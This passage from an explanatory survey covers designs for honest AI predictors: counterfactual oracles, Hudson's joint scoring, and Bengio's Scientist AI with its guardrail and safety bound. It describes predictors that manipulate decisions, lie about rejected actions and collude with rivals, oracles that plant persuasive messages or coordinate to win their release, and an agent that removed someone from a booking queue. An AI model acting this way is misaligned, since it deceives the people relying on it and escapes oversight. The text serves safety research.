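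A small leak matters more when the answer is a long text than when it is a single number. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, an honest numerical forecast scores 0.7 on average, and one erased answer in a thousand leaks. A number that is useless as a forecast but would lead people who saw it to give the maximum score would average only about 0.001. A long written answer can contain both a correct forecast and a manipulative message, so the system can attempt manipulation without giving up accuracy. If there is any chance of a leak, adding the message slightly raises the expected reward.

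Limiting the length of answers gives an oracle less room to manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers that its owners consider safe. It cannot write a persuasive message, but it can still make self-fulfilling forecasts because people always read its answers.

Earlier answers can also affect the erased cases. Observers who have read a high forecast on most days may buy on an erased day out of habit. In the market with r = 0.4, a chance run of rises could push the forecast to 0.5 and start the buying. If the buying continued on erased days, the stock would rise on 80% of those too, and the forecast would drift to 0.8. This could happen even though the oracle has no incentive to cause it, since today's answer still cannot improve today's score.

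Holtman proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the planner's imagined world, so people can read every real answer. The answer then depends on a learned model of what would happen if nobody read it. If people always read the answers, that model may have few real examples to learn from.

### Hold-out groups in medicine

The hold-out groups that Liley and colleagues suggested for medical risk scores work much like erasures. In the earlier example, treatment cut the risk of an emergency admission from 80% to 30%, and doctors treated anyone with a score of at least 50%. Suppose a hospital hides the scores of 100 out of 10,000 such patients, and the doctors do not treat those 100. About 80 of them will be admitted. A new model trained on this group will again predict 80%, so the doctors will keep treating everyone else.

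The loss is greater than in the market, because about 50 of those 100 patients would have avoided an admission if their doctors had seen their scores. With only 100 patients, the estimate of 80% would also typically be off by 4 percentage points. A larger group would give a better estimate but leave more people untreated.

Doctors can also infer hidden scores from what they have learned from other patients. If they recognise the type of patient and treat 70% of the hold-out group anyway, the admission rate in that group will be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30%, or 45%. The new model will then score these patients below the threshold, and doctors will stop treating patients who need treatment.

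### Making predictors compete

Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The single forecast with the lowest expected loss is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care. Without that care, 90% of these patients die, which makes the outcome easy to predict, and the expected loss under the Brier rule is 0.13. A forecast of 90%, which looks honest because it matches the risk without extra care, would trigger the care and have an expected loss of 0.65.

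Separate forecasts for each action allow the kind of lie that Othman and Sandholm described. If the predictor honestly reports 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital provides the care and the predictor's expected loss is 0.16. If the predictor reports 90% and 95% instead, the hospital withholds the care and the predictor's expected loss is 0.09.

Hudson's joint scoring rules remove this advantage by scoring at least two predictors against each other. Each predictor's score is its rival's loss minus its own. With the Brier loss, the part that measures unpredictability, q × (1 − q), is the same for both predictors and cancels out, leaving

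score of A = (p_B − q)² − (p_A − q)².

Making the outcome more predictable no longer helps, because it helps the rival equally. Making it less predictable does not help either.

The hospital also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, it uses the more favourable forecast for each action. In the following table, both predictors correctly report that the risk without extra care is 90%.

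| A's forecast with care | B's forecast with care | Hospital's decision | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Extra care | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | No extra care | 0 | 0 |

If each predictor aims for its own score, the forecasts in the last row are unstable, because either predictor could gain 0.56 by switching to the honest forecast. An equilibrium is a situation in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson proves more generally that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action that is really best by their own standards, and all the predictors are honest about it. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. He concludes that such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

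Forecasts for the rejected actions may still be wrong, though a rival predictor can exploit a very bad one. In Hudson's design, honesty about every action is the only equilibrium if the decision-maker always picks an action on which the predictors disagree. But with even slight noise in the forecasts, this rule chooses actions at random. A more practical method is to choose at random among actions that seem acceptable, which rewards honesty about all of them. With only one predictor, the decision-maker would have to take every action some of the time, including disastrous ones.

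The options also have to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence which dish the diner orders there. Including every dish makes the list of options much longer, but Hudson shows that the diner can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which finds the best of 1,024 meals in ten comparisons.

### The assumptions behind joint scoring

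The main proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a post about the same project, Hudson considers a predictor that knows nothing and rates all outcomes as equally likely. With two outcomes, its Brier loss is always 0.25. Subtracting this constant from the other predictor's loss doesn't change which outcomes the other predictor prefers, so it again has an incentive to steer toward predictable ones. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work for predictors with different private information, and he now doubts that one exists.

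Hudson suggests using two copies of the same model, which would have the same beliefs. This works if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed, as causal decision theory recommends. A model that expected its copy to always make the same forecast would expect a score of zero from any forecast, honest or not. Hudson says ensuring that models follow causal decision theory remains an open problem.

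Joint scoring helps less when forecasts are not tied to particular actions. Hudson proves that if a self-consistent forecast exists, the predictors can settle on one, and that if there are several, they will have no preference among them. In the toy market with r = 0.4, they would be indifferent between 0.4 and 0.8. Joint scoring therefore removes the incentive to choose the more predictable forecast but does not determine which one they choose, and Hudson warns that the result could still be disastrous.

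### Experiments with competing predictors

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose the actions that looked best. He deliberately let the training gradient pass through each forecast's effect on the decision, so ordinary training rewarded manipulation.

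Without joint scoring, the model became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, because it steered the decision-maker toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising. The differences were statistically significant.

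He created the rival in two ways, by copying the model exactly and by using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Manifund's *Avoiding Incentives for Performative Prediction in AI*, the project's funding page, notes that dropout avoids the need to train a second model.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Dropout rivals removed the behaviour faster and more completely than blocking the gradient through the decision. Using an exact copy as the rival worked about as well as blocking the gradient. This is expected because the indirect term in the gradient multiplies each change in the decision by the model's score, which is always zero against an exact copy, so the term is zero too.

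Hudson reports no major changes when he used the Brier rule, averaged the forecasts, added more predictors or trained the model on historical data first. He ran all these checks in the same small simulation. He doubts that larger experiments with current models would reveal much about future systems that pursue goals.

### The risk of collusion

The table for the intensive care unit also shows how joint scoring could fail. When both predictors give the false forecast, each scores zero, just as when both are honest. If they shared some other goal, such as preventing the extra care, they could cooperate without lowering their scores. The only incentive against this is the 0.56 that either could gain by breaking the agreement. Hudson's remedy for differences in knowledge, which is to use two copies of one model, could make this failure more likely because copies may be especially good at coordinating.

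Cooperation among predictors within the rules of the game can help the decision-maker. When three or more predictors compete and the decision-maker averages their forecasts, one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the others. Hudson proves that predictors are again honest about the best action if groups of them can coordinate to raise their own scores, because all the others can join forces against a dishonest predictor. The proof covers only groups that want higher scores.

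Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar danger with low-bandwidth oracles. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 possible answers, are safe. Two oracles that each supply half of a longer answer can together produce 1,024 messages, and one of these might persuade people to release both oracles. The remedy is to score the first oracle and shut it down before the second begins. This doesn't work for joint scoring, which has to compare the predictors on the same outcome.

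### Comparing the designs

| Design | Information lost | Main cost | Remaining route to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope AI | Everything that happens after learning stops, and the effects of using the model | Interpreting the network | Data for the next model |
| Reading without acting | The effects of people's responses | Warnings that people can't act on without a shutdown or lost data | Responses that the model observes, and the choice of which models to keep |
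| Counterfactual oracle or hold-out group | What happens once people read the answer, and feedback on most answers | Withheld answers, which in medicine can mean untreated patients | Leaks, and habits formed from earlier answers |
| Joint scoring | Reliable forecasts for rejected actions | A second predictor or second forecast, and a detailed list of options | Unequal knowledge, collusion and vague options |

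The counterfactual oracle and joint scoring suit systems that answer people's questions. Byrnes has little interest in oracle schemes for the world-model inside an AGI, because he thinks postdiction makes them unnecessary. A planner could use joint scoring to get honest forecasts for its options, but it would still choose among the options according to its own goals.

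## Scientist AI and training that ignores consequences

Scientist AI is a proposed system in which one component only makes predictions, and separate code that people can inspect determines what to do with them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the research organisation LawZero, leads the project. His team's main restrictions apply to training. People may act on the system's answers, but the results of those actions must not affect the training of the predictor that gave the answers or the engineers' choice of which version to keep.

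### The 2025 proposal

Bengio described an early version, which he called an "AI pure scientist", in a talk titled *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. It would only look for theories that explain existing data. He wanted it to keep track of many theories at once, and explained why with the example of a robot choosing between two doors. Two theories fit everything the robot has seen. According to one, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. According to the other, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right.

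If the theories are equally likely and the robot acts on one at random, there is a 25% chance that it goes left and people die. A robot that accounts for both theories goes right. Bengio suggested blocking any action whose probability of causing harm, averaged over all the theories, is above a threshold.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expanded this into a research plan. A world-model would generate theories of cause and effect, and an "inference machine" would answer questions by averaging over them. The team argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could affect the world only by stating probabilities, and its training would avoid giving it goals.

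The plan includes safeguards against hidden goals. The system learns from a fixed set of data and keeps no memory between questions. Each question has a single correct probability, so the system cannot choose between equally correct answers based on their effects. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, as with a counterfactual oracle.

That last safeguard can conflict with the rule of one correct answer. If a question assumes something to which the system assigns zero probability, the probability being asked for becomes zero divided by zero, so any answer fits. The team would have the system reject such questions.

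They also expect theories with hidden goals to carry little weight, because such theories take longer to describe. Ten extra bits of description cut a theory's initial weight by a factor of 1,024. This argument, like the dispute over deceptive predictors, depends on how many extra bits a goal needs.

### Facts and claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the plan mathematically. It focuses on one component, the Predictor, which takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), the probability it assigns to y being true.

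Before training, software converts every source into a record of something that definitely happened. Measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a certain person or organisation said something at a certain time. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The record shows only that the company said so, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the product is safe.

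Suppose the Predictor starts with a 50% probability that the product is safe. The company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were not, so the company's statement raises the probability only to 51%. An independent laboratory would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 10% of the time if it were not. If the laboratory also says the product is safe, the probability rises to 91%.

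This is Bayesian updating, and the whole training process aims at the same kind of answer. In symbols, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior (the probabilities before any data) and Dₙ is a dataset of n records. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it tries to match this target and nothing else. An honest Predictor can still be wrong because of poor data, a bad prior or too little computing power. Robert Wiblin, summarising Bengio's case, compares the Predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is.

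The labels are supposed to stop the Predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose writing it learns from. A language model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. In Scientist AI, the Predictor treats a threat or a sales pitch as a record to explain. A helper network, the Explainer, proposes explanations, one of which must be that the claim is true. The Predictor then assigns each explanation a probability.

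Outside science and mathematics, most text consists of claims, so the Predictor's training data would contain few confirmed facts on many subjects. The Predictor might then treat "X is true" as meaning little more than "people say X". Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect otherwise, chiefly that one fact can explain many people's statements, but they regard this as a premise for others to test. They suggest checking whether a trained Predictor answers "is X true?" differently from "do people say X?", and whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

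### Rules about published forecasts

The Predictor's forecasts can still change what people do. The team write Q̃ for the forecast that the system actually publishes, and they require the Predictor to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)).

This is the probability of y if the system publishes the number q. In the toy market with r = 0.4, the correct answer is 40% if the system publishes 0.3 and 80% if it publishes 0.6, because 0.6 is high enough to make the observers buy. The 2025 plan relied on asking about a world where the answer had no effect. Here the Predictor has to forecast the effect of publishing the answer, and there is one correct probability for each number it might publish.

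The Predictor may update its estimates of the future, but not of the past, on the fact that it published a number. For example, it must not treat its own forecast of 0.6 as evidence that the buyers had already heard a good rumour. Ortega and colleagues used the prize and the frog to illustrate this distinction between causing an action and observing one.

The Predictor has to learn how people respond to forecasts before anyone has responded to its own. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which a forecast affects the outcome, then adding the results to the dataset. They also assume that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. If people react to a very capable Predictor in a new way, perhaps because they trust it far more than earlier forecasters, the staged examples may be misleading.

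The remaining rules keep these effects out of training.

- **No signal through the published forecast.** Training may simulate what a forecast would cause, but it may not adjust the Predictor to change those effects.
- **No selection by results.** Engineers may not reward, rank or choose versions because of what their answers caused, or because of what someone predicts they would cause.
- **No new data during a run.** If people later observe the effects of a forecast, those observations can enter only the dataset for a future training run.

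The restaurant guide described earlier shows why the first rule is necessary. Following the full gradient would raise a forecast that was already too high. Blocking the signal through the published forecast leaves only the direct term, so training lowers the forecast toward the truth.

The third rule allows feedback between generations of Predictors. Suppose engineers train a Predictor on stock prices up to 2026, traders use its forecasts during 2027, and a new Predictor learns from the prices of both years. The old Predictor gained nothing by moving the market. But if the new dataset omits the forecasts and the traders' purchases, the new Predictor will misread the 2027 prices in the way Byrnes described. Scientist AI therefore needs a record of disclosure too, at least between training runs.

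The second rule may be the hardest to follow. A company that released five Predictors and kept the one with the best forecasting record would be selecting by results, like the engineers who kept only the copies that had moved their markets. Bengio and colleagues also say that deployment outcomes should not shape the selection of future Predictors. Read literally, this would prevent a company from replacing a Predictor for causing an accident, which most people would want it to do.

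### Shuffling the future

The ban on selection by results restricts what engineers may do. Bengio and colleagues also want a mathematical test for whether a training method favours some futures over others, so they ask what would happen if equally likely futures were swapped.

Each possible history of the world has a prior probability. A shuffle, written σ, is a reversible mapping that takes each history to one in the same set, leaves the past unchanged, and preserves all the prior probabilities. If a fair coin will be tossed on Monday, one shuffle swaps histories in which it lands heads with matching ones in which it lands tails.

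A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In the coin example, the Predictor has to give heads and tails the same probability. A training objective J, the number that training tries to reduce, is consequence-invariant if it gives a Predictor and its shuffled version the same score:

J(Q) = J(σQ).

The training process as a whole must be as likely to move from one Predictor to another as it is to move from the shuffled version of the first to the shuffled version of the second.

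Suppose events A and B are equally likely beforehand, and two Predictors are equally accurate, but one's published answers tend to bring about A and the other's tend to bring about B. Swapping A and B turns each Predictor into the other, so an invariant objective would have to score them equally. An objective that gives the first Predictor a higher score for bringing about A therefore fails the test.

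The team prove that the honest target Pₙ passes. A shuffle does not alter the dataset, which lies in the past, and by definition it preserves every prior probability, so any probability calculated from the two stays the same. A newly created neural network will almost certainly fail, because its random errors favour some outcomes over others. The team therefore require only the objective and the training process to be invariant.

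The test applies only where futures are interchangeable. If outcome A has a prior probability of 60% and outcome B has 40%, no shuffle can swap them. If the past already determines an outcome, no shuffle can change it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the random noise behind future events provides many finer shuffles, but they admit that invariance is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

### A walk that follows its forecasts

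The team's main example is a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system publishes a probability that the marker will move right, and the marker then moves right with that probability, except that the real chance always stays between 25% and 75%. Every forecast within that range is self-fulfilling, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another, and a Predictor could use its forecasts to steer the marker.

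Exchanging left and right preserves the prior, so it is a valid shuffle. A consequence-invariant Predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z),

where z is the marker's position. If it forecasts a 60% chance of a step right at position 3, it has to forecast 40% at position −3. At 0 it has to forecast 50%.

The following table applies this to three ways of steering.

| Position | Toward 5 | Toward 0 | Away from 0 |
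|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 75% right | 75% right | 25% right |
| 0 | 75% right | 50% right | 50% right |
| 3 | 75% right | 25% right | 75% right |
| Consequence-invariant? | No | Yes | Yes |

A Predictor cannot steer toward 5, because it would have to push right at both −3 and 3. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it can steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. With such steering, the marker could spend about 78% of its time at −1, 0 or 1 in the long run. Without steering, it would be on average about 80 steps from 0 after 10,000 steps.

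The last column shows another gap. A Predictor that pushes the marker away from 0 favours neither side, but it makes each step easier to predict. The expected log loss is 0.562 for forecasts of 25% or 75%, against 0.693 for forecasts of 50%. A training rule that rewarded accuracy after publication would therefore favour such a Predictor, and the mirror test would not detect the problem, because a walk and its mirror image are equally predictable. The ban on selection by results does exclude this training rule, so the two requirements are not interchangeable. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between them for future work.

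More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the marker moves around a circle and starts at a random point. All positions are then interchangeable, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must make the same forecast everywhere and cannot steer toward any particular point. The real world has fewer obvious symmetries than a circle. The team say the protection depends on how many symmetries the Predictor's questions can express, but they do not analyse this. The result for the number line also assumes that, before deployment, every possible set of published forecasts was equally likely.

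### Choosing a forecast to publish

The Predictor says what would follow from each possible forecast, and the code around it, called the Scaffold, chooses which one to publish. It looks for a self-consistent forecast, a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

In the market with r = 0.4, both 0.4 and 0.8 qualify. The Scaffold has to choose between them by a written rule that people can audit, such as picking the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. In the earlier bank-run example, this rule would select 10%, whereas an ordinary scoring rule gives 10% and 90% the same expected score.

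If no forecast is self-consistent, the Scaffold can publish one that comes close. In the market where readers treat a high forecast as a signal to sell, it could publish 0.49. The stock would then rise 60% of the time, an error of 11 percentage points, and no other forecast would be much more accurate.

The complete system can therefore choose a forecast based on the effects the forecast would have. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the choice happens in code that people can read, rather than in a neural network. But people can't tell whether the rule is a good one just by reading the code, and any rule for choosing a stock forecast will help some traders and hurt others.

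### The guardrail

Before the Scaffold publishes a forecast, a guardrail checks whether doing so would make a specified harm H more likely. It asks the Predictor for two probabilities: p₁, the chance of H if the system publishes the forecast, and p₀, the chance of H if it withholds the forecast. It then calculates

increase = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

The expression p / (1 − p) gives the odds of the harm, and its logarithm is the log-odds. A negative result counts as zero. The system withholds the forecast if the increase is at least α, a limit the designers choose. The table uses α = 0.5.

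| Risk if withheld | Risk if published | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 2% | 3% | 0.42 | Publish |
| 2% | 4% | 0.71 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Publish |

The guardrail is strict about doubling a small risk but much more lenient when the harm is already likely. Here it allows publication of a forecast that raises the risk by ten percentage points. Designers who find this unacceptable would need a lower α or a separate limit on the absolute increase.

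Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 forecasts each added 0.1 to the log-odds, every one would pass the limit for a single forecast. If the increases simply added up, a risk that began at 0.1% would reach about 96%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase from everything the system publishes. They leave it to the designers of a real system to show how the limit for each forecast keeps the total below A_safe.

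The guardrail treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. But in a hospital, withholding a risk score may leave a patient untreated, and the team say such cases need separate analysis.

The Predictor can also check the actions of another AI. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding code decides whether to allow the patch. They also want independent checks and human approval, so that safety does not rest on the Predictor alone. The 2025 plan adds that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it supervises, or the AI may find a way around it.

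The designers also have to decide what counts as harm. Lu and Bengio describe a news report about a man in Australia who asked an AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a place, and removed the person at the front of the queue. A guardrail that checked only for injuries and financial losses would probably have allowed this. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm good enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their guardrail can work with a less perfect definition, because nothing trains the Predictor to find loopholes in it.

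### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it could fail to catch a Predictor that consistently underestimates a danger. The team's main theorem bounds how often training can produce such a Predictor.

They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities in this definition come from the honest target Pₙ, so "dangerous" means dangerous according to the best reading of the available data.

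Next, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Before training, a small fraction of the Predictors in each band are dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training may make dangerous Predictors more common within a band, and C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which it does so. The theorem is

P(training gives a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

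The proof is short, and an example with two bands shows how it works. Suppose 30% of trained Predictors end up in a high-loss band and 70% in a low-loss band. Before training, one in a million Predictors in the high-loss band was dangerous, and one in two million in the low-loss band. R_shell is therefore one in a million. If training multiplies either fraction by at most 100, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most

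0.3 × (1 / 10,000) + 0.7 × (1 / 20,000) = 0.000065.

This is below the limit of C_bad × R_shell, which is 0.0001. The result holds at every stage of training. But if C_bad were a million, the limit would be 1, and the theorem would be uninformative.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The honest target is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given that a finite C_bad exists |
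| R_shell is small | Supported by informal arguments |
| C_bad is small | Supported by informal arguments |
| The honest target is itself safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Predictors approach the honest target with enough computing power | Assumed |

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If the last two statements in the table are true, the system becomes safe as computing power grows without limit. The result does not cover a Predictor that is dangerous partway through training, and training for every real Predictor stops short of that limit.

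### Whether the two factors are small

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. The team's example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. For this to happen, the guardrail has to wrongly approve about 100 important messages per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

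Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. Real mistakes may be far from independent, because a neural network uses the same weights to answer many questions. Suppose that one Predictor in 10,000 has learned too narrow a meaning of "mental harm", and that this error causes all 10,000 wrong approvals. Then R_shell is at least one in 10,000, however many messages the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would contradict the Predictor's answers to related questions, and training penalises such inconsistencies.

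An appendix replaces the two factors with a more detailed estimate for each band:

chance of danger ≤ exp(localisation + distortion + patterns − sparsity).

Localisation measures how well the quantities training responds to, such as gradient size, happen to pick out dangerous Predictors. Distortion measures how far the random starting weights favour them. The third term is the logarithm of the number of patterns of mistakes that could cause the harm. Sparsity measures how rare each pattern is. The team expect it to be by far the largest term, because the Predictor can answer an enormous number of questions and only a few matter to any particular harm. If the first three terms added up to 200 and sparsity were 1,000, the chance would be at most e⁻⁸⁰⁰. The team warn that sparsity could collapse if the dangerous mistakes barely affect the training loss.

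They argue that C_bad should be small because nothing in training points toward dangerous Predictors. But Hubinger worries that deceptive models can be simpler than honest ones. If he is right, C_bad may be large even though nobody rewards the hidden goal. If random starting weights also favour simple networks, R_shell will be larger too. Consequence-invariant training removes one reason for dangerous Predictors to appear, but this does not show that they are rare.

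Researchers could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one narrow band, but confirming the claim is harder. Random starting weights almost never produce a good Predictor, so sampling untrained networks would provide very little information about the low-loss bands where training ends. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics for estimating how common rare states are. They also suggest testing whether gradients and similar quantities can be used to identify stand-ins for dangerous Predictors, which would be a sign that C_bad is large.

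No automatic test for danger can work on every possible system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this with a hypothetical program that labels any agent as safe or unsafe. Somebody could build an agent that runs the program on itself and then does the opposite of its label, so the label would be wrong. This result does not affect the bound, which concerns how often training produces a dangerous Predictor and does not require a perfect test. However, it means that a search for dangerous Predictors may miss some.

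Neither Bengio and colleagues (2026) nor Lu and Bengio report an experiment with a Predictor trained this way. The 2026 design calls for training from scratch, which would be expensive. As a cheaper first test, the team propose further training an existing language model on labelled data with their objective. This could show whether the labels make a model more honest, but the model would start with whatever it had learned from imitating people.

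### Harms outside the argument

Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to danger that comes from the Predictor itself. They exclude misuse, such as a person asking an honest Predictor how to make a weapon, and honest mistakes. For example, if the dataset contains no sign that a drug damages the liver, the honest target will underestimate the risk, and a Predictor that matches it perfectly will approve the drug. The bound is little help with harm that a single wrong answer could cause, since such harm requires no coordination.

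The argument also assumes that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to push the Predictor toward a harmful answer. It does not cover questions written to trick the Predictor, although the team expect the labels to help, because the Predictor would treat an instruction hidden in a document as something that somebody wrote. The argument covers a single Predictor, so it does not show that several would remain safe if they responded to one another's forecasts. It also does not fully solve the problem of extracting information that a network has learned but cannot express in words.

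The largest exclusion is any agent built on top of the Predictor. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could create one by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, then acting on the answers. Even if the Predictor were completely honest, the guardrail would be the only part of the design that could stop the agent's plan from being carried out.

The argument also does not cover the AGI that Byrnes expects. That AGI's world-model keeps learning from the results of the planner's actions, whereas the 2026 proof requires a dataset that stays fixed throughout training. Engineers could freeze the world-model and retrain it periodically, but then the AGI could not learn from a conversation until the next training run, and Byrnes considers learning without that delay essential.
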